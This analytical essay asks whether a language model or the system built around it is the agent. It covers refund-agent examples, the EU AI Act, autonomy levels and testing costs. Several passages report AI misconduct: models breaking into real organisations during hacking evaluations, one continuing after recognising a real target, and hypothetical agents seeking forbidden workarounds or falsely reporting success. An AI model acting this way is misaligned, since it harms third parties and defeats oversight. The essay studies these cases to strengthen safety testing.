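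The lack of memory seems the least serious of these for a whole system, because a scaffold can keep notes from one session to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat. If slightly rewording a question leads to very different behaviour, it is hard to see that behaviour as serving a single goal.

They consider two replies. The first is that every session produces a different agent. The agent playing chess with you today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that yesterday's agent wrote with the same weights. If this is right, the agent is the session, not the model, which supports the argument for relative labels. The second reply is that the model has one stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursues it by writing poems in one session and playing chess in another. In that case, the goal belongs to the model, and the argument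 leaves out something important.

The evidence Goldstein and Levinstein cite from games doesn't settle the matter. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder, while ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same. We could describe ChatGPT-3's change as a player learning from experience, or as a model reacting to different text in its input. Goldstein and Levinstein sensibly call for tests of whether strategies in games stay the same when the prompt changes.

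#### Agents that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set a much higher standard for agency. Their example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium continually produces its own parts, and so separates itself from its surroundings. Some things are good or bad for it because they keep it alive or damage it. It also regulates its exchanges with its surroundings by moving towards food.

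A language model does none of this fully. People and machines maintain it from outside, its goals come from its training and its users, and it does nothing until it gets a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros list five things that engineers add to make models behave more like agents: memory, planning, self-evaluation, external tools and interaction with other agents. These additions bring a model closer to having the bacterium's third feature, because its earlier outputs shape its later inputs. Barandiaran and Almendros compare an ordinary model to something rolling downhill, and an extended one to something that can reshape the hill as it rolls. They still classify the extended model as an automaton, because it doesn't produce itself or have goals of its own.

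They agree that the weights alone aren't an agent, but for a reason that casts doubt on premise 1. A bacterium is an agent because of how it is organised, whether or not it has a function in anything larger. By this standard, the whole refund system isn't an agent either. That may be the right result for understanding what AI has in common with living things, but it is less useful for deciding how closely to watch the refund system, which may look for ways around a payment limit even though nothing is good or bad for it.

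### A planner is only part of an agent

A system function is what a part contributes to the system that contains it. In "the model functions as the planner", the network is the part, the refund system contains it, and its contribution is choosing the next action. In "the refund system is an agent", however, "agent" describes the whole system, which perceives, keeps track of its task, decides, acts and adapts. We can explain these capacities by analysing the system, but they aren't its function, and a system that isn't part of a larger one, such as a wild animal, could have them too.

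The refund system does have a function within the shop as a business, where it settles refunds as a human employee might. We also use "agent" for this kind of role, as when an estate agent sells a house for its owner, and premise 1 is true in that sense. But if an agent is something that pursues goals by acting, premise 1 is false, because that definition describes what the system does, not what it contributes to something larger.

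"Tool" is closer to a word for a role. A hammer is a tool because of what it contributes to someone's work. Something can therefore be both a tool and an agent. A guide dog steers its owner around obstacles and may refuse a command to step into traffic, and it is also part of how its owner gets around. Similarly, the refund system can be an agent as a whole and a tool of the shop. One agent can also be an external tool of another, as when a coding agent passes part of its task to a subagent.

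A system can do things that its parts can't do alone. An assembly line produces cars, but the worker who fits the doors doesn't. Similarly, we can't infer that a model is an agent just because its system is, or that a system isn't an agent just because its model isn't. Barandiaran and Almendros mention the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to tell him what he is doing. With them, he can follow a plan for weeks that he would otherwise lose track of within minutes.

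We can replace the original conclusion with two more careful ones. The weights alone don't function as a planner, because planning is a contribution to a system. The weights alone also aren't an agent in the engineers' sense, because a stored file doesn't perceive or do anything. This second conclusion doesn't rely on Cummins's account of function.

### Where does the agent end?

It isn't always obvious which system we should be talking about. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that something is an agent only relative to a frame, a set of choices we make before asking whether it is one. They divide agency into four conditions and argue that each depends on such a choice.

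An agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or part of the surroundings. We have the same choice with a language model. If we draw the boundary around the network alone, the output is a list of probabilities for the next word. If we include the sampler, which picks from that list, the output is a word. If we include the whole scaffold, the output may be an action such as a payment.

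An agent must also be the source of its actions. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall isn't the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues point out that formal methods for finding agents in a network of causes can give different answers depending on which variables we include.

The third condition is that an agent has a goal. The difficulty is that we can attribute a goal to anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. There is a mathematical version of this problem. Suppose we try to infer a system's goal by finding a reward $R$ that its behaviour maximises. If

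$$R(s, a) = 0 \quad \text{for every situation } s \text{ and action } a$$

then every way of behaving earns the same total, namely zero, so every way of behaving is optimal. Some reward therefore fits any behaviour at all, and we need a further principle to tell us which goals are worth attributing.

Finally, an agent adapts. A model with fixed weights gives different outputs for different inputs. We could count this as adapting, or we could say that the model never adapts because it always follows the same rule.

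Abel and colleagues say their argument is purely philosophical and that they haven't proved their claim formally. They seem right that we have to make these choices, but they go too far in calling the choices arbitrary. A security engineer who wants to know how an attacker got paid has good reason to include the payment program and leave out the office printer. Once the engineer has set the boundary and defined what counts as a goal, they can test whether the system pursues one.

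Frame-dependence also doesn't rule out the weights being an agent, because if we can draw the boundary anywhere, we can draw it around the running network. The useful question is then which traits of the refund system would remain if we kept the network and changed everything around it.

### Traits that stay with the weights

A reasonable position lies between treating agency as only a role and treating it as simply a property of the model. On this view, a trait belongs to the weights to the degree that it persists when the same weights are placed in different systems. We can assess each trait separately, and reach different answers, without having to decide whether the model "is" an agent.

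Take the tendency to look for forbidden ways around an obstacle. Suppose we put three networks in three systems, block the obvious route to the goal in 100 runs of each, and count the runs in which the network's output requests or recommends a forbidden way around. These numbers are invented:

| | Refund loop | Coding loop | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 62 | 58 | 60 |
| Network B | 8 | 12 | 10 |
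| Network C | 64 | 9 | 35 |

Network A has the trait in all three systems. Its results differ by only 4 runs, which could easily be chance, since each has a standard error of about 5. Network C has the trait in the refund loop but almost loses it in the coding loop. If we had tested only the refund loop, A and C would have looked the same.

We also need network B. If every network we tried looked for ways around obstacles in these systems, the cause might be something the systems share, such as an instruction never to give up. But B doesn't look for ways around obstacles in the same systems, so the systems alone don't produce the trait.

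To see how much is due to what, we can write the result for network $m$ in system $s$ as

$$T_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the network's effect, $\beta_s$ is the system's effect, and $\gamma_{ms}$ is whatever is due to the particular combination. For A and B, the average is 35, the networks' effects are +25 and −25, the systems' effects are zero and no combination adds or subtracts more than 2. The difference belongs almost entirely to the weights. For A and C, the networks' effects are only +12 and −12, while the systems' effects go up to 15 and those of the combinations up to 13. There we can't credit the difference to the weights without saying which system we mean.

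Test results suggest that traits vary a lot in how much they depend on the surrounding system. Models usually started repairing errors without prompting in the command-line tests, and this tendency is a good candidate for a trait of the weights. GPT-5.2's tendency to refuse dangerous chemistry requests is much less likely to be one, since it largely disappeared in DrugAgent.

#### Doesn't sugar stay soluble in a dry jar?

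Solubility is a property of sugar even when the sugar is in a dry jar. Similarly, network C might have a disposition that appears only in refund loops, and that disposition would be as much a fact about C's weights as A's disposition is about A's weights.

This objection is correct. The weights fix how the network responds to every input, so "looks for ways around obstacles in this refund loop" is true of C's weights wherever the file is. But we could say the same of anything the network does. If we have to mention a particular prompt, parser and list of external tools to describe a trait, the description is mostly about the scaffold and won't help us predict what happens in another one. "Looks for ways around obstacles whenever it has a goal" is much more useful. The criterion is therefore a matter of degree, and the fewer conditions we have to add, the more sense it makes to credit the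 trait to the weights.

#### What would count as evidence?

The systems in such a test need to differ substantially. We would learn little from a trait that persisted across three coding loops with slightly different prompts. It would be better to vary the network's role, memory, external tools and the subject of the task. The trait should be measured the same way in each system, because switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions can alter a score by itself.

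A network can also be persistent without having a lasting goal of its own. Suppose it works stubbornly on refunds or code, depending on its prompt. Its stubbornness comes from the weights, but its goals come from the prompts. To find out whether it has a goal of its own, such as Goldstein and Levinstein's example of pleasing the user, we would have to give it tasks that conflict with that goal. For example, we could give a coding agent a broken program and tell it that the user badly wants to hear that the program works. If it falsely reported success, and was just as flattering when it reviewed an essay or checked a refund, a stable goal of pleasing people would be a plausible explanation. If it flattered people only in chat, a habit of polite conversation would explain the results better.

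Researchers can also look inside the network, as they have done with grammatical number. If they found a pattern of activity that occurred when network A looked for ways around obstacles, they could suppress it and repeat the test. If the figures then fell in all three columns, that would suggest that the same mechanism in the weights produced the behavior in all three systems. If only the refund figure fell, the three similar figures in A's row would probably have different causes, and we would have less reason to expect the trait in a fourth system.

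## What follows for safety claims and rules that rely on the labels?

An online shop might reassure its customers by telling them, "The model is only a tool." Nobody can check this claim as it stands, because the same weights can advise a clerk in one system and pay customers in another. The shop has to complete it, for example like this:

> In our refund system, the model recommends either paying or refusing. The system can look up orders and refund rules, but it can't change an order, pay anyone or write to customers. A clerk opens every order and decides before we pay anything. We checked this on 1 October. We will check it again in three months, or sooner if we change the model, the prompt or the programs it can call.

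The part about payments has to describe the software, not the prompt. An instruction not to pay anyone is just more input, and the model may not follow it. If the system has no password for the payment program, no output from the model can trigger a payment.

The clerk also needs time to check. If a proper check takes 58 seconds, one clerk can do at most 496 in an eight-hour day. Once requests reach 1,000 a day, at least half of the recommendations can't get a proper check, and the claim is false. The claim needs a date because it can become false like this without any change to the software.

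Even the completed claim covers only the model's role, not whether the model tends to word its advice to persuade the clerk. Finding that out requires testing the model in several systems.

### What can the developer promise?

The shop can complete the claim because it controls the refund system. A developer that releases its weights for anyone to download controls only its own copy. Someone else can put the model in an agent loop with a payment program, or retrain it first. The developer may never hear about it and can't recall downloaded copies. A licence can forbid such uses but doesn't technically prevent them.

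The claim "Our model is only a tool" is therefore weakest when it comes from a developer of open weights. That developer can still report test results, such as that the model completed 3% of ten-step tasks in each of four agent loops. But the model may score higher in a fifth loop. Mingbird, for example, roughly tripled a small model's score without changing its weights.

A company that *uses* open weights may be able to make a stronger claim about its own system than the developer can make about the model. Huyut chose models that a bank could run on its own premises because data rules in the setting he studied exclude foreign providers. Such a bank can keep the same model file for years, record every action and decide who may add a new external tool.

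A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can promise more. It can check requests for misuse, cut off customers who break its rules, and say how long it will keep a version unchanged. If it also runs the agent loop and the tools, it can make promises about what they will do.

But the developer often can't tell what its customers have built. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session. If the model outputs an order for a financial trade, Anthropic can't tell whether the trade happens or whether a person reviews it first. In the example of the 1,000 refund requests, the developer would see the same inputs and outputs whether the shop's system paid 0, 5 or 20 people by mistake. So the developer can't promise that its model is only a tool in a customer's system, though it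 can promise to act on the misuse it detects.

### A test environment with an open connection

A completed claim can still be false. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real computer systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. According to the company's own account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that some of its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic found six runs that led to break-ins, four of them at the same organisation.

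Each test asked the model to find secret information on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the environment did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that helped run the tests.

The testers thought the containing system consisted of the model, a scaffold and some fictional machines, but it also included a connection to other people's machines. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic discovered them in late July. The testers could have filled in every part of a claim and still been wrong about what the system could reach, because finding that out required someone to try the connection from inside.

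#### Was it the system or the model?

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it adds that the distinction isn't perfectly sharp. It found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. The models had instructions to break into something and false information about where they were. Unlike OpenAI's models, they used a path that was already open. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which machines were part of the test would probably have kept them off the internet.

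There is a good case for this view. If we keep the weights and close the connection, none of the three organisations suffers a break-in. But we can also keep the connection and ask what a different model would have done, and here the three models differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was the model in the four runs that affected one organisation. In all four, its reasoning eventually identified the target as real, and it continued the attack.
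- Claude Mythos 5 produced reasoning that its action would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded, wrongly, that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model stopped when its reasoning identified the target as real, although by then it had already broken in.

So the models could reach real targets because of the system, but how far the attack went afterwards may be partly due to the model. Closing the connection doesn't change Opus 4.7's weights. If those weights make it likely to continue after such evidence, the same thing could happen in another system whose operators are wrong about its limits. Anthropic seems to accept part of this. It says that how far Mythos 5 went was less than ideal, whatever the model took its surroundings to be, and that the company will do more training in this area.

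We can't rank the three models on this evidence. Each was in a different test, so the tests may have caused the differences, and Anthropic warns that this wasn't a controlled comparison. The six runs are also on the list because they ended in a break-in, so the list leaves out any run in which a model noticed that a target was real and stopped before getting in. We therefore can't use four out of four to estimate how often Opus 4.7 continues.

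We also can't use the figure of six in 141,006, about one in 23,500, to estimate how often the models attack real targets without knowing how many of the runs had a real target within reach. A better experiment would put all three models through all three tests in an environment that was actually sealed, with convincing signs that the targets were real, and count how often each model stopped.

Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked this behaviour. It had left them off to measure what the underlying models could do. The claim about the safeguards may well be true, but it concerns a different containing system, and Anthropic's account doesn't describe a test of it. The company said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

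### How the EU AI Act divides model from system

Laws also have to specify which system they cover. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes models from systems and has no separate category for tools or agents. As the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions, recital 97 of the Act calls models essential components of AI systems but says they "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

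The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definitions, four of which matter most here:

| Term | Definition in brief | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | a machine-based system, designed for some degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings | design and operation of the whole |
| General-purpose AI model | a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that people can build into many systems | abilities of the model |
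| General-purpose AI system | an AI system that uses such a model and can serve a variety of purposes | abilities of the whole |
| Intended purpose | the use that the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales material and technical documentation | what the provider has stated |

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves all four definitions unchanged.

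#### An agent built on another firm's model

Suppose the online shop builds its refund agent on another company's general-purpose AI model. That company is the provider of the model. The agent is an AI system, and the shop is its provider, because the shop develops it and puts it into service under its own name. The shop is also the deployer, because it uses the agent. According to the Commission, the rules for systems and the rules for models both apply to agents.

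The agent probably isn't a general-purpose AI *system* if it can only settle refunds. An office assistant with the same weights probably is one, because it could write letters, book travel and analyse sales. The Act therefore classifies the two systems separately even though they share weights.

Who supervises the agent can also depend on who built it. Under the amended Act, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. The AI Office would therefore normally supervise a refund agent sold by the model's developer, while a national authority would normally supervise the shop's agent, even if both agents did the same job with the same weights.

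#### What the provider says the system is for

The strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because it is used in a listed area such as employment. A refund agent probably isn't on the list, but a system that ranks job applicants may well be. The rules for listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028.

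The classification depends heavily on the intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote such uses. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes them. The guidelines are a draft and won't be binding even in their final form, but this is a sensible way to deal with companies that advertise a system as an "AI employee" while calling it "only a tool" in the small print.

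Someone else can also change the purpose. Suppose a company buys the shop's ticket sorter and uses it to rank job applicants. If this makes the sorter high-risk, the buyer becomes its provider under the Act, even if the weights haven't changed. The original provider no longer counts as its provider, but it must give the buyer documentation and technical access and disclose known weaknesses, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the sorter into a high-risk system.

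WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that if several AI systems feed into one decision, such as agents that gather data for a system that decides, the draft classifies the whole combination as a single system. A company therefore can't avoid high-risk status by splitting an agent into parts that each look harmless. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, notes that human involvement doesn't remove high-risk status either. If a clerk rejects three quarters of a system's wrong recommendations, that changes who gets paid, but the system is still high-risk. That seems right, since a clerk's checking can deteriorate without anyone noticing. The Act treats human oversight as one of the requirements for high-risk systems, not as a way to avoid the others.

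The Omnibus also changed the definition of a "safety component", and the new wording combines two senses of "function". A component has a safety function if its *intended purpose*, which the provider decides, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger health or safety, whatever the provider intended. This second test is close to a test of the component's system function, because applying it means finding out what depends on the component in the product. If the first test were the only one, a provider could avoid the rules by describing a vital component as a convenience.

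#### Open weights under the Act

Suppliers of models and software must also help companies that build high-risk systems. A supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on what information and access the supplier will give. People who publish free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A written agreement would probably be hard to apply to a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

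The law does recognise elsewhere that control matters. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. According to a recital on this ban, providers that keep "effective control", for instance through a web interface, may have to follow up reports of misuse. Which corrections are reasonable after misuse depends partly on how the provider released the system, including whether the release was open-source. The recital concerns only this ban and a related one on child abuse material, but the same distinction would make sense for agents.

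### Autonomy as a choice about deployment

Instead of asking whether a system is a tool or an agent, we could ask how much it does without its user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named after the user's role. The examples in the last column apply them to the refund system:

| Level | User's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk gives every command, such as "find this order". |
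| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the work, and the clerk can take over at any point. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks the clerk for advice and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it fails or reaches a risky step, such as a refund above $200. |
| 5 | Observer | The clerk can read the log and switch the agent off. |

The names can be confusing because the *user* is the consultant at level 3 of this scheme, while another scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) has a level called "AI as a consultant".

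Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to sort agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Regulators and car makers already use a later example, the levels of driving automation.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes autonomy, in Feng and colleagues' account, as a "deliberate design decision, not a capability property". The shop could run the same network at all five levels by changing only the software and the clerk's instructions. Yet *Defining AI Agents* finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. This is like using only an employee's exam results to decide how much she may spend without approval. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore rates each agent separately on what it can do and how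 much autonomy its operator should allow. The capability rating informs the autonomy rating but doesn't determine it.

The two aren't completely independent in practice, since there is little point in running a poor planner at level 5. The level stated in a design document may also differ from how the system is actually used. If the clerk at level 4 approves everything without reading it, the system behaves almost as if it were at level 5. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals as an open problem at level 4. Someone has to measure an approval step to find out whether it works.

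#### What people do with the approval button

In early 2026, Anthropic measured how much autonomy users gave Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

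Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That may be partly right, but not every interruption is a safety check. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the product more from the start than those who gave up after 20.

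The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model release, which suggests that better weights weren't the only cause. Anthropic also mentions growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The smooth rise is weak evidence for this, because a long turn may just mean a slow agent or a large task, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

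Anthropic also used Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls (requests to use an external tool) from systems its customers had built. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are fairly reassuring, but 0.8% of this sample is still about 8,000 calls. People also appeared to be involved less often in more complex work, in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest.

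One of Anthropic's own models made these estimates from single calls, about systems that Anthropic mostly can't see. The estimates are still more useful than a label for deciding how closely to watch agents, because a regulator who knows only that Claude Code is an "agent" doesn't know whether its users read what they approve.

### Testing the system, the model or both

Since scaffolds can change both what a model can do and how it behaves, the obvious rule is to test every system in the form people will use. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any change to the model, the instructions, the external tools or the way the scaffold coordinates them. Huyut similarly proposes that banks validate each pair of model and scaffold. But Huyut reports that US guidance on model risk in banks, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI.

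The difficulty is cost. If a system makes no serious error in $n$ independent test runs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below the $p$ that satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 clean runs rule out an error rate above about 1%. To rule out more than one error in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 clean runs, which cost $3,000 at ten cents each. The shop can afford that for one system. But if it wants to choose freely among 3 models, 4 prompts, 5 sets of external tools and 2 permission settings, it has to test 120 combinations at a total cost of $360,000, and any update could mean testing them all again.

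The shop can save a lot by putting limits in the software. If the payment program rejects every refund above $200 and every second refund on the same order, engineers can test this by sending it a few dozen forbidden requests directly. The result holds for any network that can pay only through this program. Different safety claims therefore need new tests after different changes:

| Claim | New tests needed after |
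|---|---|
| "The payment program never pays more than $200." | changes to the payment program or to who can get around it |
| "The weights don't favour forbidden workarounds in any of six different systems." | retraining, or a move to a very different system |
| "This agent pays fewer than 1 in 10,000 customers by mistake." | changes to the weights, the scaffold, the checks or the kind of customer |

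Anthropic's open connection shows that the first kind of claim needs testing too. Such a test usually takes little effort, which makes it easy to skip.

#### Why test the model as well?

Some faults appear in every system that uses the model. The agents in Huyut's simulated bank, for example, handled only 67% to 71% of credit withdrawals correctly in every scaffold, probably because they miscounted the days. A bank that tested only complete systems would have tested five of them to find one weakness, which a short test of counting days might have found. Once someone knew about the fault, a scaffold that did the counting itself might fix it.

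Lee and colleagues also want testers to use the model without its scaffold as a baseline. If an agent gives harmful answers to 20% of requests, we need to know whether the model alone does so for 2% or 19%. If it's 2%, the engineers should look at the scaffold, but if it's 19%, a new scaffold may not help.

Tests of the model matter even more for open weights, because the weights are all that the developer hands over. To some extent this is also true of models on the developer's own servers, because the developer sees little of what its customers build. EU law makes some allowance for this. According to the Commission, a model's level of autonomy and use of external tools can decide whether it is designated as a systemic risk, and providers of such models must consider how people might use them in agents.

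Nobody can test a model's weights without a system around them. Even asking a plain question requires a prompt and a sampler, and testing whether a model can break into computers requires computers for it to attack. When Anthropic removed its usual safeguards to learn about its models, it built systems that could harm outsiders. The test environment therefore needs its own complete safety claim, including what the environment can reach and who has checked this.

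A small shop can't pay for all of this, and it doesn't need to. The developer could test each new version of the weights in several very different scaffolds, publish the results, and test a few standard configurations in more depth. A shop that uses one of these configurations unchanged could rely mostly on the developer's tests and run a trial with its own customers' messages. If it adds a payment program or removes the clerk, it would have to test the new system itself.
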